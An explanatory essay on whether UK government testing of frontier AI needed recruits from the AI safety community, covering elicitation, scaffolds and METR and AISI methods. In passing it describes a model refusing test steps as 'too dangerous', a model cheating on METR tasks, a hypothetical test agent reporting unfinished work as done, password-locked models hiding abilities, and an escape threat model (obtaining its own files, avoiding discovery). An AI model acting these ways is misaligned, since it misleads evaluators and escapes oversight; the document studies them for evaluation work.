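# Did government testing of frontier AI need recruits from the AI safety community?

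## What exactly is in dispute?

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had about 1,500 civil servants. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to take the job.

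Eleven weeks later, in a progress report of 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its researchers had more than 50 years of collective experience. It named five places where they had worked: Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind; Microsoft; Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits that work on the risks of advanced AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years. In November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

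Several of these employers belong to what people in the field call the safety community, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI that includes alignment nonprofits, related academic groups and the safety teams of AI companies. The dispute is whether the government needed recruits from this community or whether other capable engineers would have done as well. Hogarth's team measured its progress by its total years of frontier experience, but that total cannot settle the dispute because the team's progress reports do not define frontier experience. A year spent making models faster may have counted as much as a year spent testing whether a model can hack.

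### One test run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the summer of 2023 the leading example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Suppose a tester wants to know whether such a model could install a copy of itself on another computer without human help. The test below is invented, but its mishaps are based on failures that METR (2024) catalogued. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for autonomous abilities, and it was called ARC Evals until late 2023.

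On its own, a model only produces text, so it can write a command but not run it. The tester therefore writes a program called a scaffold, which gives the model its instructions and a description of its tools, in this case a command line on a sealed-off machine. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, adds the output to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The agent's task here has four parts: connect to a second machine, copy a folder of files to it, install some software there and start that software.

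In the first run, the model replies that language models cannot use networks, and completes nothing. The tester adds a sentence about the model's tools. In the second run, the model connects but then goes off task, because a bug in the scaffold has cut off the rest of the instructions. In the third run, with the bug fixed, the model copies the files and reports that the job is finished without checking, although it has used little of its text allowance. The tester adds a reminder to check. In the fourth run, the model connects, copies and installs, but the program will not start, and the model misreads the error message in the same way however the tester words the instructions.

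Only the misread error message looks like a limit of the model. The earlier runs were spurious failures, caused by a refusal, a bug or a poor scaffold. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Much of it consists of finding and removing such failures, though it may also involve further training. A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that the model could do none of the four parts, when it could do at least three. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap, and it may be larger than three parts, since a better tester might have got the program to start.

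Testers need a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, to explain why copying files in the run matters. For a model that escapes its owner's control, the steps might be to obtain its own files, earn money, rent computers, install itself and avoid discovery. Testers use this account to choose tasks and interpret scores. A score of three parts out of four is fairly reassuring if the model has to manage alone, but much less so if a human accomplice could start the program for it.

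### The two claims

The dispute is about three skills: building the agent, eliciting its full ability, and deciding what to test for. The first argument that these skills were scarce is that newcomers had little to study. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, described tests for dangerous capabilities as largely qualitative and made to order, with methods still at an early stage.

On this view, experienced evaluators had know-how that they could not fully write down. *A Starter Guide For Evals*, from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, stresses a "feeling for the model": a sense of how it will react to different prompts, what it is good and bad at, and which strategies will get a given output from it. Apollo's staff often found this hard to formalise or to pass between people with different levels of experience. Marius Hobbhahn, who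 leads Apollo, similarly described much of the expertise in *Which evals resources would be good* as "latent knowledge" that professional evaluators had built up over time. He wanted somebody to film an evaluator at work for an hour or two, so that others could see which transcripts the evaluator chose to read and what they looked for. The AI Security Institute's own *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". It provides a checklist but leaves the more intuitive parts to evolving norms among colleagues.

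People pick up this kind of know-how mainly by working together, and few had worked anywhere that did such tests. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the sort of safety testing that AISI took up had until then been possible only inside the AI companies. This slightly overstates the case, since ARC Evals, which became one of the Taskforce's outside partners, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before their release. But one small nonprofit adds little to the pool of experienced people. The argument is that a government hiring from outside that pool would have produced many false zeros like the one in the first run above. A false zero is a bad error in safety testing because it looks reassuring.

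The opposing claim is that the work was ordinary engineering with an unfamiliar material, and that any competent machine-learning engineer could have learned it within months. A scaffold is a loop around a model with some tools attached, and reading transcripts takes patience. One of METR's criteria for recognising a spurious failure in a model's disposition, such as a needless refusal, was that attentive people who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct it without domain expertise. Apollo Research's list of useful skills consists mostly of prompting, fine-tuning, software engineering and experimental design, which a good engineer will partly have already. Apollo also told beginners that the field needs less background knowledge than many others, that they could contribute from very early on, and that they could do good work without a mentor.

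The newness of the field also supports this side. If the methods were still improvised in July 2023, nobody was many years ahead. Anyone outside OpenAI and its handful of early testers could have had only a few months to develop a feel for GPT-4. According to Apollo, people develop that feel largely by playing around with the model, which anyone with access could start doing right away.

One guide supplies evidence for both sides. Its writers wanted to draw people into the field, so they had a reason to make entry sound easy. They were also professional evaluators, so they had some reason to think their craft was hard to master. The guide's two remarks are compatible, because a skill can be quick to start learning and slow to master, as chess is. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much skill the government's tests required, and "competent" and "within months" are too vague to settle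 that without looking at results.

### Four conditions

The strong form of the scarcity claim is that the skills were scarce enough to require recruits from the safety community. For that to be true, four things must hold:

1. The skill changed results. An experienced evaluator would have got materially different findings from the same model than a competent newcomer.
2. Few people had it in 2023, compared with the number of posts to fill.
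3. It was slow to learn, compared with the time the government had.
4. Its holders were mostly in the safety community.

The claim fails if any one of its parts is false. If the skill made no difference to results, a government would have no reason to care that it was rare. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives some reason to think it did make a difference. It reports that the same model does better or worse depending on its prompts, tools and scaffold, the time allowed and the user's expertise. That doesn't show how big the difference was, or whether a newcomer would have closed the gap by a third attempt.

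The government would not have needed recruits from the AI safety community if plenty of other people had the skill, or if good engineers could have learned it within a few months. The dispute is partly about how long that training takes, and a figure from METR is easy to misread as an answer. Its staff hoped that a small team could carry out their recommended level of elicitation within a month, "once they're set up and experienced". That month is the time a trained team needs for the job and doesn't include the training.

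Finally, suppose the skill mattered, was rare and took years to acquire, but most of the people who had it were programmers building commercial agents. The government would then have needed those programmers, and would have had no particular need for people who had thought about AI risk. This possibility is easy to overlook if we assume that because few people had the skill, those few were in the AI safety community.

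Someone who gives each of the four conditions a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put only about 24 percent on all four holding. They are not independent, since a skill that takes long to learn will tend to be rare, so the right figure is somewhat higher, though it cannot exceed 70 percent. The conditions may also hold for one skill and fail for another. Threat modelling for autonomous systems could meet all four while scaffold-building fails because it can be learned quickly. In that case, the government needed a few particular people and could have recruited more widely for the other posts.

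Even if all four hold, the government would not necessarily have had to hire these people, since it could get the skill through contracts and partnerships. But with a partner like ARC Evals, it would still have been relying on the safety community.

### Companies and nonprofits

The scarcity claim usually does not distinguish between work at an AI company and work at an alignment nonprofit. The Taskforce's list of September 2023 includes both, with two companies, two nonprofits and a university group. It gives no headcount for each, and does not show which teams the people from DeepMind and Microsoft had belonged to. Both companies employ many researchers who have never worked on safety.

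Press accounts emphasize recruits from technology companies. TIME's article mentions prominent researchers AISI hired away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of roughly 100 from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and doesn't mention nonprofits. But it describes the institute three years on, so it is poor evidence of who worked there in its first summer.

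Some careers fit both descriptions. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) announced Geoffrey Irving's appointment as a research director. Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that worked on proving theorems with neural networks, then led a safety team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. He counts as a member of the safety community, and he gained all of that experience at companies. Jade Leung, another early senior hire, also came from OpenAI, but she worked on governance there, so her case is weak evidence about who could build an agent.

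The distinction matters because people learn different things at companies and at nonprofits. Companies train the models, and their staff work with them before release. METR published some basic agents for others to use, and expected the companies to have significantly better ones. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving thinks that research which needs large-scale training or full access to a model's internals still goes most smoothly inside a company, although he now believes he had underrated how much independent groups can do. Nonprofits such as ARC Evals had less of that access, but they had spent their time studying what an autonomous model would have to be able to do to become dangerous. If the scarce skill was building strong agents, a company engineer with no interest in AI risk might have done the job well, and the fourth condition is doubtful. The case for recruiting from the nonprofits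 is better if the scarce skill was threat modelling.

### Useful, faster, required

People tend to use the same words for three claims of different strength. The first is that the recruits were useful, meaning that the government's testing went better with them than it would have with their posts empty. The second is that they made the testing faster, meaning that some other team would have reached the same results, but later. The third is that they were required, meaning that no other team the government could have assembled would have reached those results in time. The first claim is hardly in doubt, since the department began with one frontier researcher.

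AISI's later reputation mostly supports the claim that recruits from the safety community were useful, not that they were needed, because there is no second team that worked without them. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, was interviewed for *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from CEPA, another Washington think tank. He credited the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent, but did not say that the talent had to come from the safety community.

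Recruits can also be valuable for reasons other than skill. The CEPA article suggests that hiring from the leading companies helped the institute win their trust. Hogarth recalled a candidate in July 2023 who doubted that the Taskforce would ever get someone like Irving, which suggests that a well-known recruit can help attract others. A person can bring these benefits without being any better than a newcomer at getting a model to finish a task.

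Whether testing required recruits from the AI safety community, or was only faster with them, depends on the deadline. For a permanent institute, a three-month delay while engineers learned the work would have been a nuisance. But the Taskforce was due to present its first results at an international summit on 1 November 2023, and the same delay could have left it with nothing to present.

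## What does a skilled evaluator do, and how much of it can be written down?

METR published its guidelines for elicitation in March 2024, four months too late to help anyone prepare for the November 2023 summit. They are still a good guide to the work, because METR wrote out every step, including the ones it was unsure about. If a newcomer could run a sound test by following them, then the skill can be written down, and the shortage of skilled evaluators in 2023 was partly due to a lack of written instructions.

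### METR's procedure

METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because a thief could retrain a stolen model and the users of a public one will try prompts that no tester thought of. No evaluator can make all of those improvements in advance, so METR's method is to do a moderate amount of improvement, look at what still goes wrong, and judge which of the remaining failures someone else could easily fix.

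The evaluator starts with some post-training, the training after a model's first large run, which teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. The evaluator then gives the model a command line, room to reason in writing before it acts, and some way of handling long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If there are several versions of the agent, the evaluator tests the strongest. METR adds a check that the new model is not noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as using a tool in the right format. If it is, the evaluator has probably set something up badly.

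The evaluator then uses two sets of tasks, a development set for trying things out and a test set for the final score. On the development set, they run the agent, find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. They stop when no spurious failures are left and they have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five biggest and found new types taking their place. Any machine-learning engineer would recognise this split, which guards against tuning an agent so closely to particular tasks that its score doesn't show how well it would do on others.

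Sorting failures is less familiar. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, and real if it has no obvious fix and nobody knows whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. It also has a category for trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of its text allowance, but telling it to hurry will cause more mistakes on other tasks.

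Some failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. If an agent always underestimates how much text a plan will use, the failure is spurious because a standing reminder could correct it, but if it guesses too low on some plans and too high on others, the failure is real. Not knowing today's date is spurious because one line in every prompt can supply it, while not knowing a fact that only one task needs is real. When a browsing tool garbles one particular web page, METR treats this as a trade-off rather than a bug, because a patch for that page wouldn't help with others.

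On the test set, the evaluator reads the failed runs and handles each failure according to its label. They correct every spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the run where it failed and letting it continue, or counting it as a success. Real failures stand, provided the evaluator honestly tried to fix the main ones during development. The evaluator may patch trade-offs like spurious failures, or work on them before the test and accept whatever remains.

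Most machine-learning engineers learn to leave a test set alone once they have seen the results. METR breaks this rule on purpose, because an uncorrected bug would make a dangerous model look safe. It is stricter about changing a task after a suspicious success, because a company might be glad to explain the success away. An evaluator may then change the task only if the code has a clear bug, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier.

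The evaluator also checks the exercise as a whole. If six runs of the same ten-point task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, the instructions may have two plausible readings, or something may be crashing. The agent should succeed almost always on the easiest tasks and almost never on the hardest. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. If the total falls after the evaluator removes or redoes some runs, somebody may be manipulating the result. METR also recommends running an older model, such as GPT-4, through the whole procedure to see whether it scores roughly as expected.

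Finally, the evaluator writes a report explaining what went wrong in every test run that fell short of the top score. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically. METR would like another team to then try to prove them wrong.

### An agent with half its instructions

A worked example shows how much the score can change when a scaffold cuts off the task instructions. The scoring rule comes from METR's example protocol, and the results are invented.

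The protocol grades tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the agent's success rates across the levels to get L, then converts L into a time horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. This is roughly the task length at which the agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

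Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times at each of five levels. The scaffold cuts off any task description longer than a page, and the agent fails every run where this happens.

| Time the task takes a person | Runs with cut-off instructions | Successes with the bug | Successes after fixing and rerunning | Successes if cut-off runs count as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
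| 4–15 minutes | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 15–60 minutes | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 1–4 hours | 8 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 4–16 hours | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total, L | | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Time horizon | | 28 minutes | 74 minutes | 9.8 hours |

The bug lowers the model's horizon from 74 minutes to 28. METR suggested, as a very cautious rule, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk above 0.1 percent. So the bug alone would have put this model below the one-hour threshold.

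The totals would not have revealed the bug. Longer tasks tend to have longer descriptions, which are more likely to be cut off, so the success rate falls smoothly as tasks get harder, as it would in a working test. To find the bug, a tester has to open a failed run. They might see that the agent built a working web server but submitted it without a password, although the task asked for one. If they then check what the model received, they will see that the text stops mid-sentence. This takes no expertise in web servers or AI risk, and a tester who followed METR's instruction to read every imperfect run would find the bug.

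The last column shows the risk of following the guidelines too mechanically. METR allows an evaluator to count a spurious failure as a success. Doing that here would overstate the horizon, putting it at nearly ten hours, because most of the longer runs would have failed for other reasons anyway. METR doesn't say when to use which remedy, but a sensible engineer would rerun the tasks, and would understand why without years of experience in the field.

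Real failures are often harder to sort. When METR tried its method on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, it trained people to read 152 failed runs and pick out the most important mistake in each. METR then judged 78 of the mistakes to be spurious, 68 real and 6 trade-offs. The most common types were bad reasoning, at 28 percent, and bad plans, at 16 percent, which are much less clear-cut than a missing sentence.

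Evaluators who call a mistake spurious are predicting that it could be removed with little effort, and METR tested this prediction on a small scale. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to that point, drew new actions from the model until one was free of the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten then succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating themselves. METR also found that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised this mistake in all 20 cases it was shown, which suggests that spotting it takes no rare talent. But METR had chosen a mistake that it thought would be easy to fix, so the trial provides little evidence about difficult cases.

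### What AISI added

METR's guidelines are mostly about one team looking closely at one agent's failures. UK AISI also had to do this for several kinds of danger before a company released its model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, is largely about how to organise the work around that deadline.

AISI's solution was to test in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, the team spends another one to two weeks on elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some probing by experts. The most serious cases get several weeks of testing, which may include trials of whether people do a task better with the model's help. AISI described these tiers as the state it was working towards, and admitted that it didn't know how far a quick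 test could replace a slow one.

AISI also wrote as much as it could before the model arrived. Its staff agreed the background, tasks, scoring and even a draft of the report in advance. They could also write guidelines for elicitation, but they left the final prompts, settings and tools open because those depend on how the particular model behaves. A government could therefore have prepared most of a test without anyone who had an intuitive sense of how the model behaves, but would have needed such a person to choose the final prompts, settings and tools.

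The institute also wanted regular technical discussions with the people at each company who had the most experience testing the model, including about which elicitation techniques worked. No document could meet this requirement. Even with its own experienced evaluators, the institute thought it needed to talk to somebody who already knew the model.

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* reports that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, working at AISI, had to tune their methods separately for each model. Some models improved a lot when the prompt included a few worked answers, while others were sensitive to the setting that controls how random their output is. The team often relied on rules of thumb from past experience to decide how much effort to spend on a model. The paper records some of these rules, which are to spend longer when a new technique appears,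 when the model comes from an unfamiliar family, or when early results suggest that it might beat the previous best. A newcomer could use these rules on the first day, so part of an experienced evaluator's judgement can be written down.

The AI Security Institute's structured protocol of 2025 is an attempt to do this across the whole organisation. A team spent two months standardising how different groups ran elicitation experiments, because methods were inconsistent and lessons from one model or task often failed to carry over to another. Its checklist covers ordinary scientific precautions, such as choosing a proper baseline and running a pilot, and has researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. It also includes advice on prompts and scaffolds. AISI set up a working group for the more creative parts. By then the Taskforce had begun two years earlier and the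 institute had plenty of experienced people, so either this part of the skill is hard to write down or nobody had found the time.

By July 2026 there was an official guide for outsiders, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It is much more specific than METR was in 2024 about how to divide the data. It suggests using two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It lists tuning and scoring on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, test agents or interpret results, which are close to the parts of the work in dispute. It does refer readers elsewhere for agents, including to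 METR's protocol, so leaving them out doesn't show that nobody can explain how to test them.

### The laser that nobody could build from the paper

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of know-how that is hard to write down, which he called tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can state how sharply a cyclist must steer to stay upright at a given speed and angle of lean, but nobody learns to ride by studying this rule, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

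The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The researchers were competent and had the relevant training, but *The TEA Set* (1974) reported that none of them had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who built a working laser had all been in personal contact with somebody who already had one. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even direct contact sometimes failed. Collins later wrote that one reason was an electrical lead that had to be short. Some builders had kept it short without realising that it mattered, so they could hardly have mentioned it in an article.

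If evaluation is like this, it is doubtful that any good engineer could have picked it up. Collins's physicists were comparable to good engineers, and general competence and documents were not enough for them to learn the skill. But they didn't have to recruit the Canadians, because visits, phone calls and a few borrowed people were often enough. On this analogy, the government needed access to some experienced evaluators, and perhaps one or two on the staff, but it could have filled most of its posts with anyone capable.

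The analogy fails in two places. The first is that software copies exactly, so a tester who downloads an agent gets every detail its developers thought too trivial to mention, including the equivalent of the short lead. Documents and code together therefore pass on much more than a journal article about a laser does.

The other difference supports the scarcity side. Someone building a laser can tell it doesn't work because there is no beam, and so knows to keep trying or phone someone, but a bad evaluation still produces a score. The tester with the bug in the example above had a tidy set of results and no reason to ask for help. METR's suggestion of trying the whole procedure on a familiar model partly addresses this problem. So does its idea of testing a password-locked model, which developers have trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. A team with good elicitation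 should get the same score with or without the password. These checks would help a newcomer notice a bad evaluation, although METR did not think the password test needed to be a firm requirement.

### Has anyone managed it from documents and code alone?

Collins's study suggests a direct test. Competent newcomers would work from the public documents and software, without contact with experienced evaluators, and another team would see whether it could easily beat their results. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the evidence has to come from how people have used the existing material.

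METR's *Resources* collects much of it, including tasks, elicitation guidelines, an example protocol, a basic workbench for running tasks, and a task standard, which is a common format that lets one team run another's tasks. METR called the collection version 0.1 and expected it to contain many bugs. The package was also incomplete, and METR asked anyone testing on a large scale to get in touch about using its full infrastructure.

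AISI's software went much further. Inspect, which the institute released in May 2024, provides ready-made parts for prompting models, giving them tools, running them as agents and grading their output. Its lead developer, J.J. Allaire, came from outside the safety community. He had created ColdFusion, an early system for building database-backed websites, and founded RStudio, which makes tools for statisticians. *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (Allaire, 2024) identifies him as the staff engineer leading the work, and AISI now calls him Inspect's creator. *Joseph J. Allaire*, an online biography, dates his arrival at the institute to 2024.

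Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a shared library of tests later that year. AISI had built it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. Agent tests that had been slow and complicated to set up would now run with a single command. By June 2026, the library had more than 200 tests and Inspect itself had over 240 contributors, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its in-house software, saying that Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

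This is strong evidence that one of the disputed skills, building software for evaluators, doesn't require a career in AI safety. A newcomer to the field led the work on software so good that two of the field's most experienced nonprofits adopted it. He wasn't working from documents alone, though, because his institute already employed experienced evaluators and he could ask them what they needed.

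The spread of Inspect is much weaker evidence that newcomers can do sound evaluations. METR and Apollo already knew how. Anyone else can get a score with the single command, but the score may be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong it can be. The team, led from Princeton and including people from AISI and Apollo, ran 13 leading models on a well-known test in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. They used the simple scaffold provided by Sierra, the company that made the test. On average, the models solved 20.8 percent of the tasks in all five attempts.

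The researchers then read the logs, which record everything an agent received and did. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in the other eight. Without the faulty tasks, the average score was 40.0 percent. Comparing this with the average for all 50 tasks implies that the models reliably passed the faulty ones less than 2 percent of the time, so half of the test measured almost nothing about their ability.

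Anyone who trusted the published code's output would have reported about half the right figure. Yet the method Kirgis and colleagues used to find the faults is easy to describe. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. They had two language models check each case against the official answer, then checked the results by hand. After finishing, they learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. Because the two teams worked independently, the ability to find such faults is probably not very rare, at least by 2026.

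There is also more to read now. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for reading logs, with sample code. The team, which includes staff of AISI, METR and the US government's testing centre, notes that much of the existing knowledge was in blog posts and internal reports. AISI likewise says that the supporting machinery, such as safe places to run untrusted code, is rarely documented and that every serious team builds it from scratch. Such knowledge is missing because nobody has published it, and that is a different problem from Polanyi's bicycle, because somebody can fix it by writing a guide, as AISI did. But in the summer of 2023 the guide didn't exist, so the two problems felt the same to a government.

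### Where judgement remains

Both sides can quote METR. It holds that attentive non-experts can spot needless refusals. It also says that its guidelines are only "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and that it had not yet used them for a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that its categories are natural ones. METR could make these guesses only because its staff had watched many agents fail. But if the leading specialists were guessing in March 2024, a newcomer in 2023 was not missing a proven method.

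Experienced specialists have also made ordinary mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical error lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A good statistician from any field might have caught the statistical error.

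Some steps, such as noticing that a result is odd, still seem to depend on having seen many models. Dubois and colleagues describe a set of hacking tests on which the models did unexpectedly badly. They opened some of the low-scoring runs and found agents refusing to take key steps that they called "too dangerous". A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of these cases, since different models word their refusals differently. The rest of the investigation was methodical, but it began because somebody had expected a higher score. As a substitute for this experience, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that newcomers compare their early results with scores published by the developer or others. That works for a released model, but an unreleased one may have no published scores.

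Another is deciding when to stop. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to make the agent much better. They need to know which ideas usually work, though they don't have to rule out a lucky discovery by a team that tries a hundred. A newcomer could sign that declaration honestly just because they know so few ideas to try. Specialists find this hard too. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither did better than the best public model it had already tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the two models' abilities.

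The case for experience is strongest in predicting how much better an agent would get with another month's work. People improve at such forecasts by making them, and in 2023 hardly anyone had made many. A careful engineer can follow instructions to read a log, find a bug and keep the test set separate. How much a better forecaster would have changed the government's findings depends on the gap between ordinary and expert elicitation.

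Evaluators also have to decide what their results mean, and more experience doesn't always settle that. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes completed its tasks by what METR classified as cheating. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though METR doesn't consider its test reliable in that higher range. To choose between these figures, an evaluator needs a view about which danger the test is for. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do on honest work should prefer the lower figure, but one who fears a model that will get its way by any available means would count the cheating as part of its ability.

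## How much did skilled elicitation change the results?

In March 2024, METR tried to measure the value of elicitation. It had been improving its agents for about a year and wanted to know how much this work had added to OpenAI's own training of the models. The experiment used the versions of GPT-4 that a government tester would have faced in the summer of 2023, so it bears directly on the dispute, even though those models are long out of date.

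### METR's year of work on GPT-4

METR put together 195 tasks that it expected to be moderately easy for the agents of the time, such as repairing faulty servers, copying a simple online game and answering hard science questions with help from the web. It had not used any of them in its development work. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

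In the first half of the experiment, METR kept the scaffold almost the same and changed the model. It ran GPT-4 before any post-training, then OpenAI's March 2023 release, then the June 2023 update. In the second half, it kept the June version and changed the scaffold. The simplest of its four scaffolds had a short prompt and two tools, for typing commands and running Python code. The next used OpenAI's own format for conversations and tools. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, looking at images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

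Raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks. The June version succeeded on 30 percent with the simplest scaffold, so OpenAI's post-training raised the score about sixfold. METR's own improvements then raised it to 38 percent, a gain that METR reported as not statistically significant.

Each of those last two figures has a margin of error of 6 points either way, because the scores depend on which tasks METR happened to include. If the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, and the gain of 8 points could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 16.5. But both agents attempted the same tasks, and an easy set would have raised both scores and left the difference much the same, so the true margin is probably smaller. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the margin would be 6 points, and the whole range would be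 above zero. The work therefore probably helped, but a year of it raised the score much less than OpenAI's post-training did.

METR also tried two public agents that an outsider might have used in 2023. One was the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, and the other was a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, built with the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent performed very poorly without code that METR added to shorten very long outputs and stop commands that never finish.

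METR's experiment may have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR included some groups of tasks only after seeing an earlier agent succeed at a task in the group, and it spent only a day or two getting raw GPT-4 to work as an agent. But the experiment may also have understated what elicitation can do. METR could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the model's weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI may have trained its models less for the abilities that worry governments, in which case testers would have more left to find there.

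The 8 points might reflect METR's own skill rather than the value of skill in general, since companies whose business is selling agents might have got far more out of GPT-4. METR checked a later version of this concern in 2026.

### Commercial agents against METR's

By then, Anthropic sold Claude Code and OpenAI sold Codex, programs that turned their models into coding agents. Each company had tuned its program to its own models, while METR mostly used two general scaffolds. One was a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, requests advice before each action, has several copies of the model propose actions and several more rate them, and carries out only the top-rated one.

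In February 2026 METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It used bootstrap samples to check whether the differences could be due to chance.

A bootstrap sample imitates repeating the experiment with a different random selection of tasks. If a test has three tasks, A, B and C, a computer draws three at random, allowing repeats, so it might get A, A and C the first time and B, C and C the next. It recalculates both agents' scores for each draw. If one agent leads only because a few tasks happened to suit it, its lead will vanish in many draws. METR usually applies the same idea in stages, drawing groups of related tasks, then tasks within them, then individual runs.

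Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which leans towards Triframe, METR's scaffold, but researchers would usually want a figure below 2.5 percent before calling the difference real.

METR checked whether it had handicapped the commercial programs. It read the runs where they did much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of a stray space or line break, and rescored them. It also gave Claude Code four times the original token budget, which barely changed the result. Some handicaps probably remained, because METR's adapters were rough and both programs are designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report to the user, sometimes offering to do more work, although no user was present.

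An earlier test shows that the obvious scaffold can be a bad choice. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for coding, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The comparison is loose because the two estimates didn't use exactly the same tasks. Still, a new team could easily have assumed that OpenAI's model would do best with OpenAI's scaffold, and so reported well under half of the higher figure.

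### Larger gaps

Other researchers have found much larger differences than METR did. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the bugs with this scaffold, while the best public agent they knew to be using the same model fixed 62.2 percent.

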